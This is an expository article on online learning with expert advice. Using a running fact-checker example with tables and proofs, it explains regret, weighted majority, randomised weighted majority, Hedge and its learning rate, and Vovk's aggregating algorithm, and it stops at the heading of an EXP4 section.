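# Combining Expert Advice Online: Weighted Majority, EXP4 and Their Guarantees with Human Experts

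## The advice problem and what regret measures

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in machine learning and the theory of repeated games. A decision-maker faces the same kind of decision repeatedly, and before each one hears from several advisers, who often disagree. Afterwards the decision-maker gets some feedback on the decision and can rely more on the advisers who did well. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction with expert advice with more than five experts*, trace the problem to James Hannan and Thomas Cover, who wrote about it in the 1950s and 1960s.

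The two central algorithms are weighted majority, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1989, and EXP4, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1995. Each has a proven limit on how far it can fall behind the best adviser, whoever that turns out to be. The proofs treat the advisers as arbitrary sources of numbers. It is harder to say how useful these guarantees are when the advisers are people, partly because researchers had mostly tested such methods on simulated advisers, as Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making*.

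### One round with a panel of fact-checkers

Abels and colleagues showed people news headlines. Half were genuine, and the researchers had altered the other half by swapping the social groups involved (men for women, say). Participants rated how likely each headline was to be real on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers then fed the ratings to several algorithms, one headline at a time, and after each decision revealed whether the headline was real.

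A smaller version of this set-up will serve as an example. A website employs three fact-checkers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and runs an algorithm that turns their ratings into one. A single round goes like this:

1. *Advice.* A headline arrives, and each of the three rates it.
2. *Decision.* The algorithm settles on a rating of its own.
3. *Outcome.* The truth about the headline comes out, and the website scores every rating, its own included.
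4. *Update.* The algorithm changes how much weight each checker's next rating will carry.

In this field, an *expert* is any source of advice, skilled or not. Ana, Ben and Cleo are experts, but a language model or the rule "always answer *likely*" could be one too. The algorithm is called the *aggregator*. $N$ is the number of experts and $T$ is the number of rounds.

The score is a *loss*, a number from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The five answers become ratings of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the truth is 1 for a real headline and 0 for an altered one. The loss of a rating $p$ when the truth is $y$ can then be the distance $|p - y|$. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) score rain forecasters this way in *How to Use Expert Advice*. They explain that if a forecaster who says 0.75 announced rain with probability 0.75, the distance would equal the chance that the announcement is wrong. If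 missed fakes are worse for a website than false alarms, it can penalise them more heavily, as long as the losses stay between 0 and 1.

### Regret

The table shows five rounds. Each cell holds a rating, with its loss in brackets. The website's ratings could have come from any rule.

| Headline | Truth | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | real | 0.75 (0.25) | 1 (0) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.75 (0.25) |
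| 2 | altered | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.75 (0.75) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) |
| 3 | altered | 0.5 (0.5) | 0 (0) | 0.75 (0.75) | 0.5 (0.5) |
| 4 | real | 1 (0) | 0.25 (0.75) | 0.75 (0.25) | 0.5 (0.5) |
| 5 | altered | 0.25 (0.25) | 0 (0) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.25 (0.25) |
| **Total loss** | | **1.25** | **1.5** | **2.5** | **2.0** |

*Regret* is the aggregator's total loss minus the total loss of a chosen *benchmark*. The usual benchmark is the single expert who did best over all the rounds. With $\ell_t$ for the aggregator's loss in round $t$ and $\ell_{t,i}$ for the loss of expert $i$,

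$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t \;-\; \min_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{t,i}.$$

Ana had the lowest total loss, so the website's regret is 2.0 − 1.25 = 0.75. Regret totals each expert's losses before taking the minimum, so the benchmark is the best expert *in hindsight*, whom nobody can identify until the end. After three headlines Ben was ahead, with a loss of 0.75 to Ana's 1.0, and Ana overtook him only over the last two.

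Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues make no assumption about how the outcomes arise, and without one, no method beats random guessing in the worst case. Worst-case total loss would therefore rate every sensible method the same, so they compare the aggregator's loss with the experts' losses instead. On most sequences of outcomes, the experts do no better than guessing either, as long as there aren't too many of them, so an aggregator that guesses loses little relative to them. The hard sequences have a pattern that one expert has recognized, and the aggregator has to find that expert quickly.

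A benchmark can also be too strong. Following the best checker on each headline in the table would have led to a loss of only 0.25, but it would have required knowing in advance which checker would be best. Other benchmarks fall between the extremes, such as a weighted mixture of experts or the best sequence of experts with a limited number of switches. Regret against the best such sequence is called *tracking regret*.

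Regret can also be negative. If the website had averaged the three ratings and rounded the result to 0 or 1, staying at 0.5 for the tie on headline 2, its total loss would have been 0.5 and its regret −0.75. Abels and colleagues take negative regret as the sign of collective intelligence, because it means the group has beaten its best member. The classical guarantees only cap regret from above, so they don't establish whether an aggregator's regret will ever fall below zero.

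### What the aggregator finds out afterwards

In the table, the website learns whether each headline was true, so it can score all three checkers whether or not it followed their advice. This is *full feedback*, meaning that the loss of every expert becomes known after each round.

The website could instead ask its checkers what to do with each headline: show it as normal, add a warning, push it down the feed, or remove it. These are $K = 4$ *actions*, and each checker recommends one. Ana and Ben recommend a warning, and Cleo recommends removal. The website adds the warning, reads the complaints that follow, and scores the result as a loss of 0.3. Ana and Ben also get a loss of 0.3, since the website followed their recommendation. Cleo's loss is unknown, because nobody saw what removal would have led to.

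This is *bandit feedback*, in which the aggregator learns only the loss of the action it took. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) explain in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. Gamblers facing a row of machines learn only about the one they play. This creates a new difficulty for the aggregator, because if it stops taking Cleo's advice, it also stops learning about Cleo, except on headlines where someone else recommends the same thing.

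(With two possible verdicts and one truth, the distinction disappears. A website that learns its verdict of "real" was wrong has also learned that the headline was altered.)

Some cases fall in between. In the foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Cesa-Bianchi mentions a spam filter whose users correct it only on the emails that reach the inbox. A website that removes headlines has much the same problem, since readers cannot complain about headlines they never saw.

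### What a square-root bound promises

Whether a regret of 0.75 is large depends on the number of rounds. Over five headlines it is 0.15 per headline, which is large, but over five thousand it would be negligible. The useful measure is therefore $R_T/T$, the average regret per round. If it shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, the aggregator's average loss catches up with that of the best expert, whereas if it stays at 0.15, the aggregator is not learning whom to follow.

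It shrinks whenever total regret grows more slowly than $T$, and the classical guarantees have regret growing like the square root of $T$. For full feedback and the distance loss, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that an aggregator who knows $T$ in advance can keep its regret below

$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln (N+1)}{2}} + \frac{\log_2 (N+1)}{2}$$

on every possible sequence of outcomes. They also show that no method can improve on the constant in the square-root term when $N$ and $T$ are large. For a panel of 36, the largest group in the simulations by Abels and colleagues, the formula gives:

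| Rounds | Regret at most | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.0 | 0.160 |
| 10,000 | 137 | 0.0137 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,346 | 0.0013 |

When the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, regret grows roughly tenfold, so the average regret per round falls by a factor of about ten. Regret depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm, so it is only slightly higher with a large panel than with a small one.

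The bound is of almost no use in short games. For Ana, Ben and Cleo over five headlines, it is about 2.9, while the largest possible total loss is 5. It is not much more useful to a website that checks a few dozen headlines with a large panel. The guarantee also covers only the total, so any single decision can still be as bad as possible.

A more serious limit is that regret does not measure how good the benchmark is. In the headline experiment, average accuracy was 0.524 for men and 0.554 for women, where guessing would give about 0.5. The best member of a panel will usually beat the average, but suppose the best of 36 checkers is right 55% of the time. Over 10,000 headlines, that checker makes 4,500 mistakes. The guarantee allows the aggregator 137 more on average, which is excellent regret, but the website would still be wrong about 46% of the time. If every expert is poor, an aggregator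 with low regret makes poor decisions, and more data cannot push the guaranteed error rate below the best expert's.

### Adversaries, and why the advice can come from anywhere

The proofs assume an *adversary* who sets the advice and the losses to make the regret as large as possible. An *oblivious* adversary fills in the whole table of ratings and truths before round 1, as in an archive of old headlines with old ratings. An *adaptive* adversary fills it in row by row and can react to what the aggregator has done so far, like a forger who watches which fakes get past the website and writes the next one accordingly. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi add that the difference matters only if the aggregator makes some of its choices at random. Otherwise, anyone who knows its rule can work out all its future decisions at the start, so the forger could prepare everything in advance.

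No real panel is this hostile, but a bound that holds for the worst possible table holds for every table, including the one Ana, Ben and Cleo produce. They may be careful or lazy, copy each other, or get worse every Friday. The bound requires no model of this behavior, because its proof assumes nothing about how the numbers were produced. A pollster's margin of error, by contrast, depends on the assumption that the sample was random. In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1995) assume only that losses lie between 0 and 1, and they let the adversary see how the aggregator has spread its weight before choosing the losses. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) relies on this generality in its proofs, where the guarantee must cover experts that use data from earlier rounds and so change as the game goes on.

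Under an adaptive adversary the bound still holds, but it is harder to interpret. Ana's total of 1.25 comes from a run in which the website made its own decisions. Had it followed Ana every time, the forger would have seen different decisions and perhaps written different headlines, and Ana's total might have been 0.5 or 3. Slivkins (2019), in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, still finds the comparison meaningful where the aggregator's decisions have little effect on the best expert's losses. Where the effect is large, *policy regret* is a better measure. It compares the aggregator's performance with how an expert would have done if the aggregator had followed it throughout.

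When outcomes are random, *expected regret* averages the gap to whichever expert turned out best in each run. *Pseudo-regret* measures the gap to the one expert who is best on average, and is never larger than expected regret. If all the checkers toss fair coins, every aggregator has a pseudo-regret of zero, but Slivkins shows that its expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T \log N}$, because some checker will have been lucky.

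Mathematicians are still working out the exact worst case. In the strategies they study most, the adversary ranks the experts by their record so far, splits them into two groups by rank, and tosses a coin to decide which group does well next. The best split is known for up to five experts in the limit of long games. Calder and Drenska proved that with six or more experts no single split is best in every situation, and nobody has yet identified the adversary's best play in those games.

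### Where the headline itself comes in

So far the aggregator has ignored the headline's content. Algorithms for the related *contextual bandit* problem, which Zhou (2015) reviews in *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, use this kind of information. Before each choice, the algorithm sees some side information (the *context*). It then picks one of $K$ actions and learns the result of that action only. Here the context might be the headline's wording, topic and source. One simple approach is to run a separate learner for each context, but almost every headline is new, so almost every learner would get only one round and have no chance to improve.

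Expert advice offers a way around this. The checkers read the headline, and the aggregator uses only their advice. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the context as reaching the forecaster only through the experts' advice, and they make no assumptions about how the experts arrive at it. An ordinary bandit algorithm is measured against the best single action, such as adding a warning to every headline, which is a weak standard. With expert advice, the algorithm is measured against the best checker, who can recommend a warning for one headline and removal for the next.

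Ana may give good advice on headlines about age and poor advice on headlines about ethnicity, but an aggregator that receives only recommendations cannot distinguish the two kinds of headline. The remedy is to add a fourth expert to the panel, a rule that repeats Ana's advice on age and Ben's on everything else. This rule counts as an expert under the definition above, and under full feedback adding it raises the regret bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of experts.

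## Weighted majority and Hedge, 1989 to 1997

Suppose a website has 16 fact-checkers, each of whom labels every headline "real" or "altered". One of them is never wrong, but the website doesn't know which one. It can find that checker quickly with a simple rule. For each headline, the website takes a majority vote among the checkers who have made no mistakes so far, and once it learns the truth, it drops everyone who got it wrong.

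Whenever the website makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining checkers were wrong, so at least half of them leave. Sixteen checkers become at most eight, then four, then two, and after the fourth mistake only the perfect checker remains. With $N$ experts, one of them perfect, the website makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes however long the game lasts, or at most 9 for a thousand experts. J. M. Barzdin and R. V. Freivalds published a scheme of this type in 1972, later called the *halving algorithm*.

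This method fails when no checker is perfect. The website permanently drops even the best checker after one misread headline, and if every checker makes at least one mistake, the panel eventually has no one left.

### Weighted majority

Littlestone and Warmuth's 1989 algorithm reduces a checker's influence after a mistake instead of ending it. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a revised version with full proofs, give two variants with the same guarantee. Their basic definition changes the weights only in rounds where the aggregator itself is wrong. The variant that changes them in every round works like this:

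1. Every expert starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the aggregator adds up the weights of the experts who say "real" and the weights of those who say "altered", and goes with the larger total. It can break ties either way.
3. Once the truth is out, the aggregator multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by a fixed number $\beta$, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the halving algorithm again. Any larger value means that no single mistake eliminates anyone.

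Here is a run with $\beta = 1/2$ and four checkers, Ana, Ben, Cleo and a newcomer, Dev. Each cell shows the checker's verdict (R for real, A for altered) and, in brackets, their weight at the start of the round.

| Headline | Truth | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Weight for R / A | Website | Total weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | R (1) | A (1) | A (1) | A (1) | 1 / 3 | A, wrong | 2.5 |
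| 2 | A | A (1) | R (0.5) | A (0.5) | R (0.5) | 1 / 1.5 | A, right | 2 |
| 3 | R | R (1) | R (0.25) | A (0.5) | A (0.25) | 1.25 / 0.75 | R, right | 1.625 |
| 4 | A | R (1) | A (0.25) | A (0.25) | A (0.125) | 1 / 0.625 | R, wrong | 1.125 |
| 5 | A | A (0.5) | R (0.25) | R (0.25) | R (0.125) | 0.625 / 0.5 | R, wrong | 0.8125 |
| 6 | R | R (0.5) | A (0.125) | A (0.125) | A (0.0625) | 0.5 / 0.3125 | R, right | 0.656 |

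Relying on track records led to a mistake on headline 4, where Ana's three earlier correct answers let her outvote three colleagues who were all right. It helped on headline 6, where Ana was right and the other three were wrong. After six headlines she holds 0.5 of the remaining total weight of 0.656, and the others could outvote her only if she made two more mistakes while they made none.

After six rounds, the website has made three mistakes and Ana has made one. A plain majority vote would also have got three headlines wrong, and it would have tied on two more, so six rounds are too few to show much. Ten rounds can also be too few. In a ten-round example from Sauerwald's lecture slides, *Learning with Experts*, the weighted vote of three experts is wrong five times and the best expert three times.

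The weights depend on nothing except how many mistakes each expert has made. (Other methods estimate each expert's accuracy and fit the weights to that.)

### Why the number of mistakes has a limit

Littlestone and Warmuth rightly call their proofs, which track the total weight $W$ of all the experts, "surprisingly simple". Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, gives the argument for the case where each wrong expert's weight is halved.

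At the start $W = N$. When the aggregator makes a mistake, the experts on the wrong side held at least half of the total weight, because otherwise they would have lost the vote. Their weight halves, so $W$ loses at least a quarter of its value. (In the table, the three mistakes multiplied $W$ by 0.625, 0.69 and 0.72, all below 0.75.) When the aggregator is right, $W$ can fall but never rises. After $M$ mistakes, therefore,

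$$W \le N \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^M.$$

But $W$ can't fall too far, because it includes the weight of the best expert. If that expert has made $m$ mistakes, their weight alone is $(1/2)^m$. So

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m \le N \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^M,$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$M \le \frac{m + \log_2 N}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N).$$

With 16 checkers, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the bound is 2.41 × (10 + 4) = 33.7, so the website makes at most 33 mistakes. The limit is the same for a hundred headlines or a million, provided the best checker makes only 10 mistakes.

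The argument works for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and the general bound is

$$M \le \frac{\ln N + m \ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

A gentle penalty ($\beta$ near 1) makes the aggregator slower to find the good experts, but it makes fewer excess mistakes once it has found them. For 16 checkers and $m = 10$, the bound with $\beta = 0.9$ is 74, much worse than the 33 for halved weights. With $m = 1{,}000$ it is 2,108, against 2,419 for halved weights.

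The bound improves if several experts are good. If $k$ experts each make at most $m$ mistakes, the final total weight includes all of their weights, so $\log_2 N$ becomes $\log_2 (N/k)$. With four good checkers among the 16, the limit falls from 33 to 28. A website with a reason to trust Ana can also give her more weight at the start, which tightens the guarantee relative to her and loosens it relative to everyone else.

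When the aggregator knows in advance a limit $k$ on the best expert's mistakes, some weights do slightly better than powers of $\beta$. In *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1994) imagine replacing each expert with many copies, each of which flips the expert's verdict on a different set of at most $k$ rounds. One copy of the best expert flips exactly that expert's mistakes and is therefore perfect, so the halving algorithm works on the copies. The aggregator doesn't have to simulate them, because sums of binomial coefficients give the number that survive. For 16 experts and $k = 10$, this *binomial weighting* guarantees at most 29 mistakes, whereas no choice of $\beta$ brings the weighted-majority bound below 33.

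### The factor of two

All these bounds exceed $2m$, and no deterministic vote can guarantee fewer than $2m$ mistakes. Suppose a panel has two experts, Ana, who calls every headline real, and Ben, who calls every headline altered. The forger from the adversarial setting can predict the website's verdict and supply a headline that makes it wrong, so after 11 headlines the website has made 11 mistakes. Exactly one of Ana and Ben is wrong each time, so they have made 11 mistakes between them, and the better of the two has made at most 5. Littlestone and Warmuth use this construction to prove the limit for every deterministic rule.

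The forger's attack depends on predicting the website's verdict. If the website tosses a fair coin to choose between Ana and Ben, and the forger has to commit to a headline before the toss, the website makes 5.5 mistakes on average in 11 rounds, whatever the forger does.

*Randomised weighted majority* applies this to a whole panel. It keeps the weights and the update, but instead of taking a vote, it picks one expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follows that expert. Let $F_t$ be the share of the total weight on the wrong side in round $t$. This is also the probability of a mistake, so the expected number of mistakes is the sum of the $F_t$. The update multiplies the total weight by $1 - (1-\beta)F_t$, which is at most $e^{-(1-\beta)F_t}$. Comparing the final total with the best expert's weight, as before, gives

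$$\beta^m \le N e^{-(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[M]}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{m \ln(1/\beta) + \ln N}{1-\beta}.$$

For 16 checkers, $m = 10$ and $\beta = 1/2$, the bound is 19.4, compared with 33 for the deterministic vote. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the $\ln N$ term grows and the factor in front of $m$ approaches 1, compared with 2 for the deterministic vote.

The saving comes from rounds like one in which 51% of the weight is on the wrong side. The total weight falls by only about a quarter under either rule, but a deterministic vote makes one full mistake, while the randomised rule makes only 0.51 of a mistake in expectation.

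The website can make more mistakes than expected, but it is unlikely to make many more. Littlestone and Warmuth show that if the expected number of mistakes is at most $b$, the chance of making more than $(1+a)b$ is at most $e^{-a^2 b/3}$, for any $a$ between 0 and 1. With $b = 19.4$, the chance of more than 38 mistakes is below 0.2%. This bound requires the website to make a fresh random draw each round. Reusing one random number for the whole game gives the same expected value if the headlines don't react to the website's verdicts, but it doesn't protect against an unlucky run.

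Volodimir Vovk found a different rule for setting the probabilities, with a bound exactly half the deterministic one, or 16.9 in the running example. Optimal bounds came much later, in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023), which covers general classes of prediction rules. It shows that if the best rule makes $k$ mistakes, the least possible number of mistakes is $2k$ plus extra terms for deterministic methods and $k$ plus extra terms for randomised ones. The extra terms depend on how rich the class is, and for randomised methods they grow only with the square root of $k$.

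A website that publishes ratings doesn't need to randomise. Littlestone and Warmuth also analyse a version that outputs the weighted average of the experts' ratings, and its total distance loss obeys the same bound as the randomised rule. The factor of two applies only to an aggregator that has to commit to a yes or a no.

### What they claimed about noisy data

In the abstract of their 1992 paper, Littlestone and Warmuth describe the algorithm as robust when there are errors in the data. They take a pool of fixed prediction rules and count the *anomalies*, the rounds in which the best rule in the pool disagrees with the recorded answer. Anomalies can arise because no rule in the pool captures the true pattern, because someone recorded the answer wrongly, or because the available information doesn't determine the answer. The bounds hold in all these cases, since each anomaly is a mistake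 by the best expert.

Suppose that one of the 16 checkers is perfect, but the website records the wrong answer for 50 headlines out of 1,000. The halving algorithm drops the perfect checker at the first wrong record. Weighted majority with halved weights makes at most 2.41 × (50 + 4), or 130, recorded mistakes. The randomised version with $\beta = 3/4$ expects at most 69. So robustness here means that each wrong record adds a limited number of mistakes, a little over two for a deterministic algorithm and as close to one as the designer likes for a randomised algorithm. Littlestone and Warmuth prove that no deterministic algorithm can get this factor below two and no randomised algorithm can get it below one. These bounds don't guarantee that the mistakes will stop, and if a steady 5% of records are wrong, the recorded mistakes will continue.

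They suggest that with statistical noise it might help to raise $\beta$ slowly over time, but they kept it constant in all their proofs. The 1994 paper on binomial weights instead describes a way to protect a single learning algorithm from noise by running many copies of it and giving each copy a different version of the feedback. If there are few errors, one copy receives clean data, and the master algorithm has to find that copy.

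The bounds count mistakes against the *recorded* answers, which creates a further problem with human checkers. If the person recording the answers shares Ben's blind spot, Ben's errors count as correct and the weights shift towards Ben. The guarantee still holds, but it is relative to the recorded answers, including the wrong ones.

### Hedge

Weighted majority handles verdicts that are right or wrong, while Freund and Schapire's *Hedge* handles any loss between 0 and 1. They introduce it with the example of a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let friends place the bets, splitting a fixed sum among them before each race according to how well they have been doing. The gambler wants to do nearly as well as if the luckiest friend had bet all the money.

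The aggregator starts with equal weights, and in each round gives expert $i$ a share $p_{t,i}$ equal to that expert's weight divided by the total. Its own loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses, $\ell_t = \sum_i p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}$. Then it updates

$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, and $e^{-\eta}$ takes the place of $\beta$. A loss of 1 multiplies an expert's weight by $\beta$, a loss of 0.5 multiplies it by $\sqrt{\beta}$, and a loss of 0 leaves it unchanged.

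In the table of ratings, Ana, Ben and Cleo had losses of 0.25, 0 and 0.5 on headline 1. With $\beta = 1/2$, their weights become 0.84, 1 and 0.71, and their shares 33%, 39% and 28%. On headline 2 their losses were 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, so Hedge's loss is about 0.52. An equal split would have lost slightly less, 0.5, because Ben's good start gave him the largest share just before he had the largest loss.

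Depending on the problem, the shares can be sums of money or probabilities of following each expert. If the loss is *convex*, meaning the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses, the aggregator can output the weighted average of the ratings and do at least as well as the formula. The distance loss and the squared loss are both convex.

Hedge does need full feedback. (EXP4 keeps the same update and replaces the losses it can't see with estimates.)

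#### The proof

Once again the total weight links the aggregator to the best expert. In one round it changes by the factor

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_i p_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}.$$

The logarithm of this factor is at most $-\eta\,\ell_t + \eta^2/8$. The first term is the logarithm's value when all the experts have the same loss, and the second is a correction for the spread of their losses. The second derivative of the logarithm with respect to $\eta$ is the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1, and such a variance is at most 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, the correction is therefore at most $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{4} \cdot \eta^2 = \eta^2/8$.

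Adding up over $T$ rounds, and writing $L$ for the aggregator's total loss,

$$\ln \frac{W_{T+1}}{N} \le -\eta L + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

The final total weight is at least the weight of the best expert, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if $L^*$ is that expert's total loss. Putting the two together and dividing by $\eta$,

$$R_T = L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the cost of starting out ignorant, and a higher learning rate reduces it. The second is the cost of reacting to each round's losses, and a higher learning rate increases it. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, and then

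$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln N}{T}}, \qquad R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

*Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) gives the learning rate and the bound in this form. For $N = 16$ experts and $T = 1{,}000$ rounds, the learning rate is 0.149, so an expert with a loss of 1 keeps 86% of their weight. The regret is at most 37.2, or about 0.037 a round. Doubling the number of experts to 32 raises the bound only to 41.6.

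Freund and Schapire's own 1995 bound on regret is $\sqrt{2\tilde{L} \ln N} + \ln N$, where $\tilde{L}$ is a limit, known beforehand, on the best expert's total loss. The bound is therefore smaller when at least one expert is known to be very good. If all one knows is that $\tilde{L}$ can't be more than $T$, the bound is 77 in the example, which is looser than 37. But if the website knows that its best checker will lose at most 100 over the 1,000 rounds, the bound drops to 26.

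Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella (2022) point out in *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* that the other bound, $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$, can be improved for small panels, since it is asymptotically optimal only when $T$ and $N$ both grow. In the exact solutions that Calder and Drenska collect, the least possible regret with two experts and many rounds is about $0.40\sqrt{T}$, compared with Hedge's bound of $0.59\sqrt{T}$. With five experts, the figures are $0.69\sqrt{T}$ and $0.90\sqrt{T}$.

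### The cost of a wrong learning rate

The formula for the learning rate contains $T$, and a website may not know how many headlines it will check. The general bound makes it easy to see what a bad guess costs. For 16 experts and 1,000 rounds:

| Learning rate | Weight kept after a loss of 1 | Cost of starting ignorant | Cost of reacting | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 (a tenth of the best) | 99% | 186 | 2 | 188 |
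| 0.074 (half) | 93% | 37 | 9 | 47 |
| 0.149 (best) | 86% | 19 | 19 | 37 |
| 0.298 (double) | 74% | 9 | 37 | 47 |
| 1.49 (ten times) | 23% | 2 | 186 | 188 |

Setting the learning rate too high or too low by a factor of two raises the bound by a quarter, while a factor of ten raises it fivefold. The rate therefore doesn't need to be precise, but it should have the right order of magnitude. For example, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a simplified proof with $\eta T/2$ where the sharper one has $\eta T/8$, so it recommends a rate half as large. At that rate, the sharper bound is only 25% above its minimum.

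If the rate is far too low, the aggregator stays close to a plain average of the panel. If it is far too high, the aggregator follows whoever is ahead at the moment, which can work badly. Suppose Ana loses 0.5 and Ben loses 0 in the first round, and after that they take turns losing 1 while the other loses 0, starting with Ben. From the second round on, whoever is ahead loses 1 in the next round, so an aggregator that follows the leader loses 1 every round, while Ana and Ben each lose about half as much.

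*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) concludes from the formula that slower rates suit long games and faster ones suit large panels. If the website above keeps using 0.149 for 100,000 headlines, its regret bound is about 1,880, compared with 372 at the right rate. With a fixed rate, the bound on average regret can't fall below $\eta/8$, here about 0.019 a round, however long the game goes on.

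A panel with many good experts calls for a lower learning rate. If regret is measured against, for example, the top tenth of the panel instead of the single best expert, the bound contains $\ln 10$ instead of $\ln N$, but only if the learning rate is set for that fraction. *A parameter-free hedging algorithm* (2009) mentions one way to cover all fractions at once, which is to run about $\log N$ copies of Hedge side by side, each with a learning rate for a different fraction.

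### When nobody knows how long the game will last

The crudest solution is the *doubling trick*. The website runs Hedge for one round, then starts afresh for two rounds, then for four, and so on, each time with the right rate for that stretch. The total regret is at most a constant multiple of the ideal bound. In the example it is at most 88, against 37 for a website that knew $T$ from the start. The trick is also wasteful, because each restart throws away everything the website has learned about its checkers.

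A smoother method lowers the learning rate over time. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) uses $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\ln N / t}$ in round $t$, which keeps the regret at most $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ for every $T$ at once. This bound is 53 in the example and always $\sqrt{2}$ times the bound for known $T$. Since $\beta = e^{-\eta}$, lowering the learning rate means slowly raising $\beta$, which Littlestone and Warmuth had suggested for noisy data.

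It also helps to let the rate depend on the losses so far. *AdaHedge*, one of the methods in *From Many Models, One* (2025), a study of macroeconomic forecasting, does this and needs no advance knowledge of $T$ or of the size of the losses. Its regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t^2 \ln N} + S_T\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\ln N + 2\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the gap between the best and the worst expert's loss in round $t$, and $S_T$ is the largest such gap. If the 16 checkers' losses never differ by more than 0.25 on the same headline, the bound for 1,000 rounds is 15. This makes sense, since it hardly matters whom the website follows when the checkers mostly agree.

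*Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) gave the first algorithm for two experts with the least possible regret when the length of the game, $T$, is unknown. For large panels, the relative increase in regret from not knowing $T$ vanishes. Calder and Drenska report that in September 2026 Yang Cai and colleagues published an algorithm that does not need to know $T$ and whose bound at every moment is $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$ times a factor that approaches 1 as the number of experts grows. The factor approaches 1 slowly, so the result is not very informative for a panel of 16.

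### Vovk's aggregating algorithm

Under some loss functions, regret need not grow with $T$. In 1990 Vovk published the *aggregating algorithm*, which uses the same exponential weights as Hedge but makes a single prediction whose loss is lower than the weighted average of the experts' losses, whatever the outcome.

This is sometimes possible because of the shape of the loss. Suppose two checkers have equal weight, and one rates a headline 0 while the other rates it 1. Under the distance loss, the website can answer 0.5 and lose 0.5, which is the average of the checkers' losses of 0 and 1. The *squared loss* $(p-y)^2$ is curved, so the same answer loses only 0.25, while the checkers' average loss is still 0.5.

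A loss is *$\eta$-mixable* if, for any weights and any predictions by the experts, there is always some prediction whose loss is at most

$$-\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \sum_i p_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}$$

for every possible outcome. The sum inside the logarithm is the factor by which the total weight changes in that round. An aggregator that always finds such a prediction has a total loss of at most $-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln (W_{T+1}/N)$. The correction of $\eta^2/8$ per round, which made Hedge's regret grow, never enters, as *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) explains. What remains is the cost of starting out ignorant,

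$$R_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta},$$

and $T$ has dropped out. The learning rate is now a property of the loss, so there is nothing to tune either.

For outcomes of 0 or 1, the squared loss is 2-mixable, so with 16 experts the total regret is at most 1.39, however many rounds there are. The *logarithmic loss*, which is $-\ln q$ when an event the forecaster gave probability $q$ happens, is 1-mixable. For this loss, the best prediction is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, and the weight update is Bayes' rule. The distance loss isn't mixable for any $\eta$, because on the two opposed checkers no prediction does better than 0.5 on both outcomes.

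For the squared loss, finding the right prediction takes a small calculation. Suppose Ana has two thirds of the weight and rates a headline 1, and Ben has one third and rates it 0.25. With $\eta = 2$, the formula limits the website's loss to 0.128 if the headline is real and 0.478 if it is altered. The weighted average of the ratings, 0.75, would lose 0.563 on an altered headline, which is over the limit. Vovk's algorithm can predict 0.5 plus half the difference between the two limits, which is 0.675. This loses 0.105 on a real headline and 0.456 on an altered one, both within the limits.

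A website that has to answer on a five-point scale can't use this prediction. Rounding it up to 0.75 exceeds the loss limit for altered headlines, and rounding it down to 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 on a real headline, which exceeds the limit for real ones. The small constant regret therefore depends on the aggregator being able to predict any number. A website that must either publish a headline or pull it again has regret that grows with the square root of $T$.

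## EXP4: learning from the result of one choice, 1995 to 2002

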